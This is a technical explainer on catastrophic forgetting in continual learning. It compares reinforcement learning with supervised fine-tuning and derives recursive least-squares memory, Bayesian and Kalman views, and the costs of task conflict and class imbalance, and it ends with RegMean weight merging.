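Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that learned Spanish after pretraining in *Forgetting in Language Models*. To limit forgetting, they had each model generate text before fine-tuning, then penalized changes in its predictions on that text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

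The second model had little spare capacity. Even when Marek and colleagues trained a small model on both languages together until it stopped improving, it could not reach a low loss on both. The heavily trained model also started with better English, so it had more to lose. In a fairer comparison between models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Most of the models had at most 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from size and loss without measuring how much information a model held.

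Self-generated text nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity. A model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Ordinary training wiped out the earlier skills, but the model forgot nothing when training included self-generated examples of them. The penalty also nearly eliminated forgetting when the much larger Llama 3.2 1B learned the hardware description language Verilog, so a lack of capacity did not cause that model's forgetting under ordinary fine-tuning. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, but needed proportionally more training steps.

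Compressed language models often store each weight as one of 16 levels, and every value between two neighbouring boundaries rounds to the same level. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) let training move each weight only between its two boundaries, so rounding always restores the original file. This strictly limits the room for new facts. Each weight starts a task where the previous task left it, and its remaining room is the distance from there to the nearer boundary. They taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model four sets of 500 facts in sequence.

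| After task | Recall of task 1 (%) | Recall of newest task (%) | Mean remaining room (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 33.5 | 42.7 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 19.9 | 35.8 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 29.7 | 1.69 |

Each update after the first task left about 82.5% of the room available before it, and by the end, recall on the first task had fallen to 31% of its original level. All four tasks share a template, vocabulary and distribution, so the experiment measures the effect of repeated updates rather than a change in the kind of data.

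Longer sequences suggest that the shrinking room is not what causes the forgetting. After six tasks, the model recalled 12.6% of all 3,000 facts. Replaying earlier facts alongside the new ones, within the same intervals, raised this to 31.0%, and the first task kept 84.8% of its original recall instead of 19.3%. The weights could therefore hold far more than plain sequential training left in them. Training on all 3,000 facts at once gave 61.2% recall, so order loss was 48.6 points without replay and 30.2 with it.

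Limited room for the weights to move does not fully explain the decline in new learning either. A control run that kept the whole interval available for every task recovered only about a quarter of the lost ability to learn new facts. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the function that keeps each weight inside its interval. This function flattens near the boundaries, where gradients become too small to move the weight.

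### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Even when a model has room for both tasks, how much it forgets depends on which solution to the new task it finds. Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce answers from an outside source, while reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and reinforces the good ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter model, and on a simulated robot task. They trained dozens of models with different settings to find each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on older benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

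Their explanation is that many ways of answering solve a task equally well. Reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already tends to give, so the model stays close to the original. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards answers from an outside source, even ones it would rarely give. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far the model moved by comparing its outputs on the new task before and after training, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

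They tested this on a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on only the digits. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so the task had many equally good solutions. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of weight change explained only 34–58%. This fits the linear theory, in which the smallest change to the weights doesn't necessarily change the old answers least. When supervised training used the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

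In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, that reinforcement learning forgets less, and traced the advantage to training on the model's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning forgot much less when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers written only once, before training began, were not enough to achieve this.

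Later results on the KL divergence are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison had only six measurements. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning but learned the new task more slowly.

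In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting came from poorly chosen training settings. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered supervised fine-tuning's score on the new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older skills. In one experiment from *Retaining by Doing*, retuned supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

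Tuning did not close the gap on every task. On bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older skills. Self-distillation, which trains the model on its own attempts, guided by a copy that has seen the correct answer, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Most of the new comparisons used self-distillation rather than reinforcement learning, and Shenfeld and colleagues had tried a wide range of settings. The advantage of reinforcement learning is therefore probably smaller than the first studies suggested, but the new comparisons do not rule it out.

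Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the loss appeared in tests where the model has to write out an answer, such as code or mathematics. Multiple-choice scores were comparatively stable. Losing access to knowledge that the model still stores would produce this pattern, but the two groups of tests also measure different abilities, which could also explain the difference. A model with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

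### What a new head can repair

A method that recomputes only the head can do no better than the best head for the current features. It can restore access to information that those features still carry. In the biography experiment, for example, the collapse came from a change in the output scores that was the same for every old fact of a given kind, and a refitted head could in principle cancel it. Recomputing the head cannot recover features that the backbone no longer computes, or add capacity to a network that has none left. Freezing the backbone prevents the loss of features, but later tasks can then use only the features it already has.

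## How a least-squares memory keeps everything it has seen

The loss of a least-squares memory still includes the errors on old tasks, unlike the loss in gradient training on a new task alone. If the error is squared and the model is linear, the old data affect the loss only through the two sums G and M, whose size does not depend on the number of examples.

### Why two sums are enough

Let task t have features X_t and targets Y_t. For any weights W, the squared error on that task is

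‖X_tW − Y_t‖² = tr(WᵀX_tᵀX_tW) − 2 tr(WᵀX_tᵀY_t) + ‖Y_t‖²,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The data enter only through X_tᵀX_t, X_tᵀY_t and a constant that does not involve W. Adding up the tasks and the ridge penalty gives the joint loss:

L(W) = tr(WᵀGW) − 2 tr(WᵀM) + λ‖W‖² + constant.

Its gradient is 2(G + λI)W − 2M. Setting this to zero gives W = (G + λI)⁻¹M, which is the only solution for any λ above zero.

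Each XᵀX is a sum with one term, xᵀx, per example, and the order and grouping of the terms don't change the sum. A learner that receives the examples one by one, or in tasks of any size and order, therefore ends with the same G and M, and so the same W, as a learner that has all the data at once. Order loss is zero on every task, even if the tasks conflict. The only requirement is that the learner add λ once, when solving for W, rather than once per task.

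The learner can also remove an example by subtracting its xᵀx and xᵀy from the sums, which leaves exactly the solution it would have reached without that example. But G and M do not show what each task contributed, so the learner cannot use them to calculate its error on task 1 alone.

Tasks A and B from the earlier example show the calculation. Task A has input (1, 0) and target 1, and contributes [[1, 0], [0, 0]] to G and (1, 0) to M. Task B has input (0.707, 0.707) and target 0, and contributes [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] to G and nothing to M. So

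G = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], M = (1, 0), G⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 3]].

As λ goes to zero, the solution approaches G⁻¹M = (1, −1), which solves both tasks, whereas gradient training left a squared error of 0.25 on A. With λ = 0.01, the ridge solution is (0.981, −0.961), which leaves a squared error of 0.0004 on A. The penalty causes this error, and training on both tasks at once with the same penalty would produce it too.

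### Recursive least squares

A learner can use recursive least squares, which Peng and Vidal trace back to Gauss, instead of solving the whole equation again for every batch. The method keeps the current solution W and the inverse matrix P = (G + λI)⁻¹, and corrects both when a new batch X, Y arrives.

The first step updates P. The new batch adds XᵀX to G, and the Woodbury identity gives the new inverse from the old one:

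P_new = P − PXᵀ(I + XPXᵀ)⁻¹XP.

The only matrix left to invert has one row per new example. With one new example, that matrix is a single number, so the update takes on the order of d² operations instead of d³.

The second step updates W. The new solution has to satisfy (G + λI + XᵀX)W_new = M + XᵀY. The old solution satisfies (G + λI)W = M, so the right-hand side equals (G + λI + XᵀX)W + Xᵀ(Y − XW). Multiplying both sides by P_new gives

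W_new = W + P_new Xᵀ(Y − XW).

A gradient step of size η on the same batch would give W + ηXᵀ(Y − XW). Recursive least squares uses the same correction, Xᵀ(Y − XW), but multiplies it by the inverse of G + λI instead of by η, where G already includes the new batch. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue g, which measures how strongly the inputs so far cover that direction, the inverse scales the correction by 1/(g + λ), so the weights change much less along well-covered directions than along new ones.

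In the example with λ = 0.01, task A leaves w = (0.990, 0) and

P = [[0.99, 0], [0, 100]].

The model predicts 0.700 for B, whose target is 0. A gradient step would lower both weights equally. Recursive least squares lowers the first by 0.0095 and the second by 0.961, because A's data contain no information about the second weight. The resulting weights are (0.981, −0.961), the same as those obtained by solving from G and M directly.

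As λ goes to zero, this becomes another known method. The matrix λP becomes a projection that removes every direction in which past inputs lie, so a correction cannot change any old output. Peng and Vidal show that several continual learning methods designed for deep networks reach the solution that least squares reaches in this limit, provided they are applied to a linear model that can fit all tasks perfectly.

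### Bayesian regression, forgetting factors and the Kalman filter

The same formulas come out of probability theory. Suppose that each target is xw plus random noise of variance σ², and that before any data the learner's belief about each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². Bayes' rule then gives a normal distribution for the weights after the data, with

mean (G + λI)⁻¹M and covariance σ²(G + λI)⁻¹, where λ = σ²/τ².

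The mean is the ridge solution, and P measures the learner's remaining uncertainty, up to the factor σ². In the example, the 100 in P means that the second weight is still almost completely unknown after task A. The learner starts each task with its belief from the previous one, so it can discard the old data. The Stanford course notes *Continual Learning* point out that processing data one point at a time is exact for this model. For most other models, the exact distribution has no compact form.

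The notes also identify this procedure with the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Here the quantity is the weight vector w, which stays constant, and each example is a measurement. If the weights do change, the filter adds a matrix Q to the covariance before each update. This increases the uncertainty in the current estimate, so new data count for more. Suppose a single weight with input 1 drifts by a random amount of standard deviation q per step. When q is much smaller than σ, the filter in effect averages over roughly the last σ/q observations.

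Engineers often get a similar effect by multiplying G and M by a forgetting factor β, slightly below 1, before adding each new example. An example that is k steps old then has weight βᵏ, so the solution now depends, by design, on the order of the examples. With β = 0.99, the weights never sum to more than 100, so the learner has an effective memory of about 100 examples.

The Kalman filter can also give every task its own weights, as long as the linear rule relating each task's weights to the previous one's is known. Peng and Vidal prove that a backward pass through the tasks then never increases the expected error of the earlier estimates, and can reduce it. Using separate weights requires knowing which task each input belongs to at test time.

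### What "absolute memorization" means

Much of the recent interest in these methods comes from *ACIL* (Zhuang, Weng and colleagues, 2022), which applied recursive least squares to image classifiers that learn new classes in phases. The method trains a network on the first set of classes with backpropagation and then freezes its backbone. A fixed layer of random weights expands the features to a higher dimension, and ridge regression fits the head. After that, the method updates only W and P.

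Their central theorem covers a head that grows. When a phase brings new classes, the updated head is

W_new = [W − P_newXᵀXW, P_newXᵀY].

The right block holds the columns for the new classes. The left block is the recursive least-squares correction to the old columns, with target zero because none of the new images belongs to an old class. By the theorem, this head is identical to the one ridge regression would give on the data from all phases together.

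Zhuang and colleagues call this property "absolute memorization". It means that the head has zero order loss, but accuracy on the old classes can still change, because the joint solution changes as more classes have to be separated using the same features.

They also say the method protects privacy, by which they mean that it stores no past examples, and they note that other fields may define privacy differently. The difference can matter because, after a single example, G is xᵀx, and anyone who holds G can recover the features x up to sign.

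The proof needs four conditions:

- The features stay fixed. If the backbone changes, G and M describe features that the network no longer computes, and without the old inputs nobody can recompute them.
- The loss is the squared error. A sum of quadratic functions is again quadratic, with a fixed number of coefficients. Most other losses do not add up this way.
- The output is linear in the trained weights. If two layers train at once, the loss contains products of their weights, and G and M no longer determine it.
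- The arithmetic is exact, or close enough to exact.

Classification normally violates the second condition because the usual loss is logistic. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) reports that, with this loss, learners that store old models and examples do worse than learners trained on all the data at once, and that combining stored examples with a penalty on weight changes has not closed the gap. ACIL and related methods meet the condition by fitting class labels, coded as zeros and ones, with squared error.

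### Storage, computing cost and lost precision

G has d² entries, and M has d entries for each output. A common vision transformer produces d = 768 features per image, so G has about 590,000 entries and takes 2.4 megabytes at 32 bits per number. Solving the equation takes up to about d³ operations, which is fast at this size. With 100,000 features, G takes 40 gigabytes, and solving the equation directly takes roughly 10¹⁵ operations. G is symmetric, so only about half of its entries need to be stored. Storing the features of every example still takes less space if there are fewer than about d/2 examples.

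These figures are for the head alone. One can treat a whole network this way by approximating it as linear in all its weights, but a network with ten million weights would then need a matrix of 10¹⁴ entries. Peng and Vidal note that a separate matrix for each layer takes much less memory. Researchers used such layer-wise updates around 1990 to speed up training and later revived them to reduce forgetting. It has remained unclear how much these layer-wise versions forget.

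Rounding is a less obvious problem. Solving the equation divides by the eigenvalues of G + λI, which greatly amplifies rounding errors along directions with tiny eigenvalues. The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, measures how severe this amplification can be. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so a condition number of 10¹⁶ can leave none of them correct.

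Peng, Agterberg and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *LoRanPAC* when they expanded image features into 100,000 random features. The largest eigenvalues were around 10¹¹ and the smallest nonzero ones around 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 10¹⁶. The model had more features than examples, so in theory it could fit all the training data perfectly. But after a certain number of tasks the tiny eigenvalues appeared, and at that point the training error exploded and test accuracy collapsed. In a table of test scores this would look like catastrophic forgetting, although exact arithmetic would have prevented it.

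A larger λ helps because it keeps every eigenvalue of the regularized matrix at or above λ. With λ = 10,000, the condition number in this case would fall to about 10⁷. But the penalty also shrinks the solution in every direction whose original eigenvalue is not well above λ. Peng and colleagues report that RanPAC, an earlier method of this kind, was sensitive to the choice of λ, especially over long sequences of tasks.

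After each task, their own remedy combines the directions kept so far with the new features, computes a singular value decomposition (which sorts directions by strength) and discards the weakest directions. It keeps M in full. Without truncation, final accuracy was close to zero, but discarding at least 5% of the directions gave stable results. Storing k directions takes about dk numbers, and processing a task with m examples takes on the order of d(k + m)² operations.

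The truncated solution no longer exactly equals the joint one. Peng and colleagues prove bounds on its training and test error that depend on the sum of the largest eigenvalues discarded at each task, one per task. If the discarded eigenvalues are around 10⁻⁵, the sum after a thousand tasks is about 0.01, which is negligible next to the eigenvalues that remain.

### Keeping less than G

Most continual learning methods for deep networks cannot afford G, and their shortcuts turn out to be approximations of it. Let w_old be the ridge solution for all earlier tasks. The loss on those tasks is quadratic and has its minimum at w_old, so it equals

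constant + (w − w_old)ᵀ(G + λI)(w − w_old).

The joint solution is therefore the w that minimizes the error on the new task plus this penalty for moving away from the old weights. The familiar methods replace G + λI with something that takes less memory to store. Plain gradient training keeps only w_old and uses it as the starting point. Weight anchoring uses a single number μ for all directions. Elastic weight consolidation keeps one number per weight, and other methods keep a few directions. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, note that a full matrix can in principle eliminate forgetting, but that practical systems use diagonal ones to save memory and computation.

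To show what each shortcut loses, the table gives the total squared error on tasks A and B after training on them in either order, with the best possible penalty strength in each case and negligible λ.

| Kept from the first task | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights as a starting point | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Old weights, uniform anchor | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Old weights and the diagonal of G | 0 | 0.333 |
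| Old weights and all of G | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal is sufficient when A comes first, because A's input involves only the first weight and the off-diagonal entries of its G are zero. When B comes first, training leaves the weights at (0, 0), and every entry of G is 0.5. With the off-diagonal entries, the penalty allows the weights to change by equal and opposite amounts, which doesn't affect the error on B. Without them, the penalty discourages any change in the second weight, so the learner never reaches (1, −1), whatever the penalty strength.

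#### Only the old weights

With a uniform anchor, the influence of old tasks fades. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression*, Zhao, Su and Yang (2025) write the anchored solution as a sum of separate ridge estimates, one per task. Each new task multiplies all earlier contributions by λ/(s + λ) along a direction in which its inputs have variance s. If s = λ, every new task halves them. After eleven tasks, the newest has half the total weight and the first about 0.05%, whereas the joint solution would give each about 9%.

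An anchor that grows with the number of tasks can counteract this. If every task covers all directions equally, G is a growing multiple of the identity matrix, and an anchor that grows at the same rate is exact. This helps explain why Levinstein and colleagues' increasing penalty improves on a fixed one. Shorter training has a similar effect. Karpel and Soudry show that if the tasks' true solutions are random draws from one distribution, the best fixed step size for T tasks with N gradient steps each falls roughly as (ln T)/(NT). The best step size for 1,000 tasks is therefore about 3% of the best one for 10. With this step size, training does nearly as well as the best uniform anchor.

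When tasks cover different directions, no single anchor strength is right. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) studies a learner that may carry only d numbers from one task to the next, just enough for the old weights. Its two tasks share the same true solution but have noisy targets. Without an anchor, forgetting is severe if a direction that matters in the first task hardly varies in the second, because a very noisy estimate for that direction then replaces the good one from the first task. A stronger anchor reduces this damage but, as in Ibrahim's circuits, holds back learning of the second task. For some pairs of tasks, joint training succeeds while the anchored learner fails at every strength.

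In *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) give an example with two weights. The first task's inputs have variance 1 along the first weight and a small variance ε along the second, and the second task's inputs have the reverse. After the first task, a good learner should keep the first weight near its learned value and readily revise the second. For suitable values of ε and sample sizes, a uniform anchor can give an error arbitrarily many times larger than a well-chosen matrix penalty does. They also prove that over any number of tasks, the matrix penalty reaches an error of the same order as joint training.

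#### One number per weight

Elastic weight consolidation sets the penalty on each weight from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. For a linear model with normally distributed noise, the full Fisher matrix is G divided by the noise variance (and also by the number of examples, if averaged over them), so the method keeps only the diagonal of G. In a deep network, it also treats the old loss as quadratic, which is only an approximation.

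Levinstein and colleagues cite experiments in which a uniform anchor often did about as well as a diagonal penalty. Karpel and Soudry looked for conditions under which giving each weight its own strength helps, and proved that a uniform anchor fails in one simple case, where each task has fewer examples than features and the true solution differs from the starting weights in only a few entries. A diagonal penalty can free those few weights and hold the others still.

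#### A few directions

Gradient projection methods store features of old inputs and, before each update, remove the part of the gradient that lies along them. In a deep network, they do this separately in every layer. Peng and Vidal prove that every layer's outputs on the old inputs then stay exactly the same, even if the network is nonlinear.

But every new task adds directions that later updates can't use. Once the stored features span the whole space, the projection removes the entire gradient and the network can no longer learn. Practical versions therefore store only the strongest directions, so the guarantee no longer holds. A least-squares memory can still learn at that point because it penalizes changes along stored directions more heavily instead of forbidding them. The joint solution determines how large each change is.

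*Continual Learning with Recursive Gradient Optimization* (Liu and Liu, 2022) stays closer to recursive least squares. In a deep network, the counterpart of G is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For each layer, the method sums approximate Hessians from the old tasks and multiplies each new gradient by the sum's inverse, which it updates with the recursive formula. It reached 82.22% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, slightly better than a separate network for each task. However, the network was given the task each image came from, and used this to rearrange its features differently for every task. The derivation also assumes that the weights stay close to the old solutions, so the method has no exact guarantee.

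### How much memory is enough

Li, Wu and Braverman made memory size an explicit part of the theory in *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization* (ICLR 2026). They again studied two linear regression tasks with a shared true solution, but let the learner store k directions for its penalty along with the old weights. Storing more directions lowers the error over both tasks, and beyond a threshold the learner does about as well as joint training.

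Their negative result shows why a penalty built from too few directions can be useless. Suppose the first task's inputs are spread evenly over k + 1 perpendicular directions, and each of these directions appears with probability 1/n in any one of the second task's n examples. Any penalty built from k directions then leaves an error that does not vanish as n grows, because at least one direction is unprotected. The second task contains one example of that direction on average, and that single noisy observation can overwrite an estimate based on n/(k + 1) examples.

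In the positive result, the directions to keep are those with a probability of at least 1/n in the first task, where n is the number of examples per task. The learner can expect to see each of these at least once. If the probability of the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i² and each task has 10,000 examples, about 80 directions suffice, even with many thousands of features. If all directions are equally common, there is no such reduction. According to the paper's poster, finding the strongest directions takes a lot of computation for neural networks. Li and colleagues suggest using a random compression of the matrix (a sketch) instead, which takes less.

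These results concern average error when both tasks have the same true solution. A learner that has to match the joint solution exactly, whatever data come next, cannot keep less than G. To see this, take two histories with different values of G, and follow both with the same new inputs X, which include d independent examples. The joint solution is

(G + XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(M + XᵀY).

The least-squares solution's sensitivity to the new targets Y depends on G, so two histories with different G require different solutions for some Y. A learner that stored the same summary for both would get at least one of them wrong. In general, the learner must therefore store the d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers in G, in addition to M. It can store less only if G is known to have special structure, for example because the inputs span only a few directions.

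Avoiding forgetting is harder outside least squares. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, by Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, shows that an algorithm that avoids catastrophic forgetting optimally will in general need perfect memory of the past and have to solve an NP-hard problem, a class for which no efficient general method is known. *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022) proves that, for classification in a standard theoretical framework, a learner that sees each of k tasks once needs memory proportional to k in the worst case. Going through the whole sequence c times reduces the memory needed, and the training data stored by the paper's algorithm then grow only as k^(2/c).

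Linear least squares is an exception to both limits. Its fixed-size summary keeps all the information needed to find the joint solution, and finding that solution takes at most about d³ operations, however many tasks came before.

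## What the joint solution does when tasks conflict

A least-squares memory has no order loss, but it can still do badly on an old task when tasks conflict. How badly it does depends on how far apart the tasks' individual solutions are, how much their inputs overlap and how much data each task has.

### A weighted average of the tasks' solutions

Let each task have its own sums, Gᵢ = XᵢᵀXᵢ and Mᵢ = XᵢᵀYᵢ, and let Wᵢ be the least-squares solution for task i alone. Then GᵢWᵢ = Mᵢ, so M is the sum of all the GᵢWᵢ, and without a penalty the joint solution is

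W = (ΣGᵢ)⁻¹ ΣGᵢWᵢ.

The joint solution is an average of the tasks' solutions, weighted by the matrices Gᵢ. A task gets more weight if it has more examples or larger features, and it gets weight only along the directions its inputs cover. A ridge penalty adds λI to the first sum and nothing to the second, so it acts like one more task whose solution is zero.

Peng and Vidal illustrate the average with two tasks of one example each. The first pairs the input 2 with the target 4, and the second pairs 1 with 1, so their solutions are 2 and 1. The joint solution is (2·4 + 1·1)/(4 + 1) = 1.8. It is closer to the first task's solution because the average weights each task by its squared input. Each task alone can be fit exactly, but the joint solution has a squared error of 0.16 on the first task and 0.64 on the second.

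With several features, the matrix-weighted average need not lie between the tasks' separate solutions. In the earlier examples, gradient training from zero gives (1, 0) on task A alone and (0, 0) on task B alone. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0), fits neither task. The matrix-weighted average is (1, −1), which fits both, because A's data determine only the first weight, which must be 1, and B's data determine only the sum of the two weights, which must be 0.

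For a single output, moving the weights from Wᵢ to W raises the squared error on task i, summed over its examples, by (W − Wᵢ)ᵀGᵢ(W − Wᵢ). Take any two tasks A and B, and let Δ = W_A − W_B be the difference between their solutions. The joint solution then differs from W_A by −(G_A + G_B)⁻¹G_BΔ and from W_B by (G_A + G_B)⁻¹G_AΔ. Putting these into the two increases and adding them gives the total excess error:

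Δᵀ(G_A⁻¹ + G_B⁻¹)⁻¹Δ.

Doubling the distance between the solutions quadruples this error. The matrix in the middle is never larger than G_A or G_B in any direction, so the total error stays small when one task has little data, even if the joint solution fits that task very badly.

The excess error is zero if the tasks share a solution. It is also zero if no direction lies in both tasks' input spaces, because the matrix in the middle is then G_A(G_A + G_B)⁺G_B = 0, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. The two spaces do not have to be perpendicular; those of tasks A and B, for example, are 45° apart.

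### Opposite answers to the same input

The conflict is greatest when two tasks give opposite answers to the same input. Suppose the input 1 should give +1 in task A and −1 in a new task C. The joint solution is then a single weight equal to the mean of all the targets.

| Examples of A and C | Joint weight | Squared error on A | Squared error on C | Mean over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
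| 50 and 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 99 and 1 | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 3.92 | 0.04 |

With equal data, the model predicts 0, which is wrong for both tasks. With 90 examples of A and 10 of C, it predicts 0.8, which is nearly right for A but has the wrong sign for C. The excess error is 36, of which C's ten examples account for 32.4. The formula above gives the same total, since Δ is 2 and the matrix in the middle is 90·10/100 = 9. The mean error over all examples falls as C becomes rarer, so an overall score can look good while the model fails completely on C.

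The final weight is 0.8 whichever task comes first, so task order does not cause the model's failure on C. The usual forgetting score, however, depends on the order. If C comes first, its squared error rises from 0 to 3.24 when A arrives, which the score counts as severe forgetting. If C comes last, the score counts only A's rise from 0 to 0.04, because the model never learned C.

Peng and Vidal warn that recursive least squares can perform badly on every task, because it assumes that all tasks share one true solution. If the solutions differ, the method still returns the best single compromise, which may be far from all of them.

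### Identical images with different labels

In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) distinguished forgetting from task conflict, which they called interference. They used images each containing two handwritten digits. The first task was to name the top-left digit and the second was to name the bottom-right one, so only the labels changed. A network with a single head lost the first task almost completely, even with elastic weight consolidation or a method that stores old examples. Giving each task its own head solved the problem.

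A network with one head can give only one answer per image, so it can be right on both tasks only when the image's two digits match. If the digits are independent, they match in a tenth of the images, so average accuracy over the two tasks cannot exceed 55%. A network that solves the second task perfectly, and is right on the first only when the digits match, reaches that limit. A better method could have divided the errors differently between the tasks but could not have reduced their total, so the single head's failure does not mean that these methods protect old tasks badly.

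Kessler and colleagues explain that if two tasks cover the same inputs but have different targets, the targets for an input have two peaks, while a model trained with squared-error loss fits a single peak at their mean. They argue that such conflicts are common in reinforcement learning, where two tasks may differ only in the reward. For example, an agent in a building with four rooms may have to go down in one task and left in the other, from the same starting point. Its stored experience then contains the same situation and action with different rewards, so replaying it does not help.

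### Common classes and rare ones

Tasks can also conflict without contradictory labels. When class labels are coded as zeros and ones, the column of M for a class is the sum of its images' features. A class with few images therefore has a small column in M and usually small weights in W, so its scores tend to be lower than those of common classes with similar features.

Sezer (2026), in *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry*, measured this effect with ridge regression on features from a frozen vision transformer. The CIFAR-100 images were split into ten tasks, with 100 times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. Accuracy was 67.8% on the common classes and 7.2% on the rare ones. The order of the tasks caused none of this gap, because the classifier is exactly the ridge solution for all the images together.

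Sezer then rescaled the fitted weights so that every class's column had the same length. Accuracy on the rare classes rose to 39.2% and average accuracy rose by 16.0 points, with no clear change on the common classes. Rescaling adds no data, so the features must already have contained enough information to recognise many more of the rare images. It also leaves G and M unchanged, so the result still does not depend on the order of the tasks.

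But on balanced data, the same rescaling lowered average accuracy by 5.4 points. It began to help somewhere between 2:1 and 5:1 imbalance. The direction of the effect was the same with a second dataset and a second backbone. Sezer also mentions AIR, a closed-form method that reweights the classes during fitting. Reweighting can help rare classes because their images differ from those of common classes. In the example of A and C, the inputs are identical, so giving both tasks equal weight only moves the answer from 0.8 to 0.

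Replacing the zeros and ones in the targets with vectors of equal length that all have the same angle to one another, which trained networks tend towards on their own, does not help. Sezer proves that a ridge head then makes exactly the same predictions. If the columns of A are the new target vectors and s is the row of ordinary scores, the new scores are sAᵀA. This multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each, so the highest score stays the highest.

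Such a set of vectors also has to change whenever a new class arrives, because at most one of the old vectors can belong to the larger set. An exact update preserves the targets it was given even if their meaning has since changed, so when Sezer kept the old vectors and added new ones, M mixed incompatible codes. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 94.8% to 1.0% by task 9, and forgetting was four times that of the ordinary head.

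### Predictions for inputs between tasks

Interpolation can mean predicting outputs for inputs that lie between those of two tasks, or averaging the weights of separately trained models. In the first sense, a linear model's output at a mixture of two inputs is the same mixture of its outputs at those inputs. Suppose that A's input is (1, 0), with target 1, and that C's is now (0, 1), with target −1. The tasks don't conflict, so the joint solution (1, −1) fits both, but this doesn't guarantee correct predictions for inputs that neither task contains. Halfway between the two inputs, the joint solution predicts 0, which may be sensible if the target varies smoothly but not if it switches abruptly from one value to the other.

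As the tasks' inputs move closer together, a small error in the features can change the prediction more. If C's input is only 10° from A's, the weights that fit both tasks are (1, −11.4). The prediction then drops from 1 at A's input to −1 at C's, and it is 2.97 at 10° on the other side of A's input.

A ridge penalty with λ = 0.01 reduces the weights to (0.60, −6.9) but leaves a squared error of 0.16 on each task. When nearly identical inputs have opposite targets, the joint solution therefore either makes unstable predictions or leaves error on both tasks. Expanding the features with a random layer, as ACIL does, may move similar inputs further apart, but identical inputs still produce identical features.

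### Averaging separately trained weights

Many fine-tuned models are public but their training data are not, so researchers try to combine the models by averaging their weights. Plain averaging ignores what each model's data determined about its weights. For tasks A and B, it gives the weights (0.5, 0), with squared errors of 0.25 and 0.125, although other weights solve both tasks.

RegMean, which Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, introduced, uses the matrix-weighted average instead. It looks for the weights W that best reproduce each model's outputs on that model's own inputs, by minimizing

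Σ‖XᵢW − XᵢWᵢ‖².

The solution is again (ΣGᵢ)⁻¹ΣGᵢWᵢ. It can be computed from each model's weights and Gᵢ, without labels or raw data. If all the Gᵢ are equal, it reduces to the plain average of the weights. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) divides each Gᵢ in the formula by the number of examples, so that a large dataset does not outweigh a small one.

For a single linear layer whose Wᵢ are least-squares solutions, this is exactly the joint solution. Jin and colleagues applied it separately to every linear layer of a transformer and took plain averages of the remaining weights. The matrices take about as much memory as the model itself, and computing them takes one pass through the data. The unmodified formula gave useless results with some models. Multiplying the off-diagonal entries of each Gᵢ by 0.9 (or 0.1 for T5 models) fixed this, and is equivalent to penalizing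 movement away from the individual models' weights.

Five versions of the language model RoBERTa-base were each trained to classify emotions in a different kind of text, then merged. The average score was 21.3 with plain averaging and 38.7 with RegMean. Joint training scored 47.8, and the separate models averaged 51.0. Task conflict thus lowered the score by about 3 points, and merging with RegMean instead of training jointly lowered it by another 9. For models based on T5, plain averaging and RegMean differed by less than a point.

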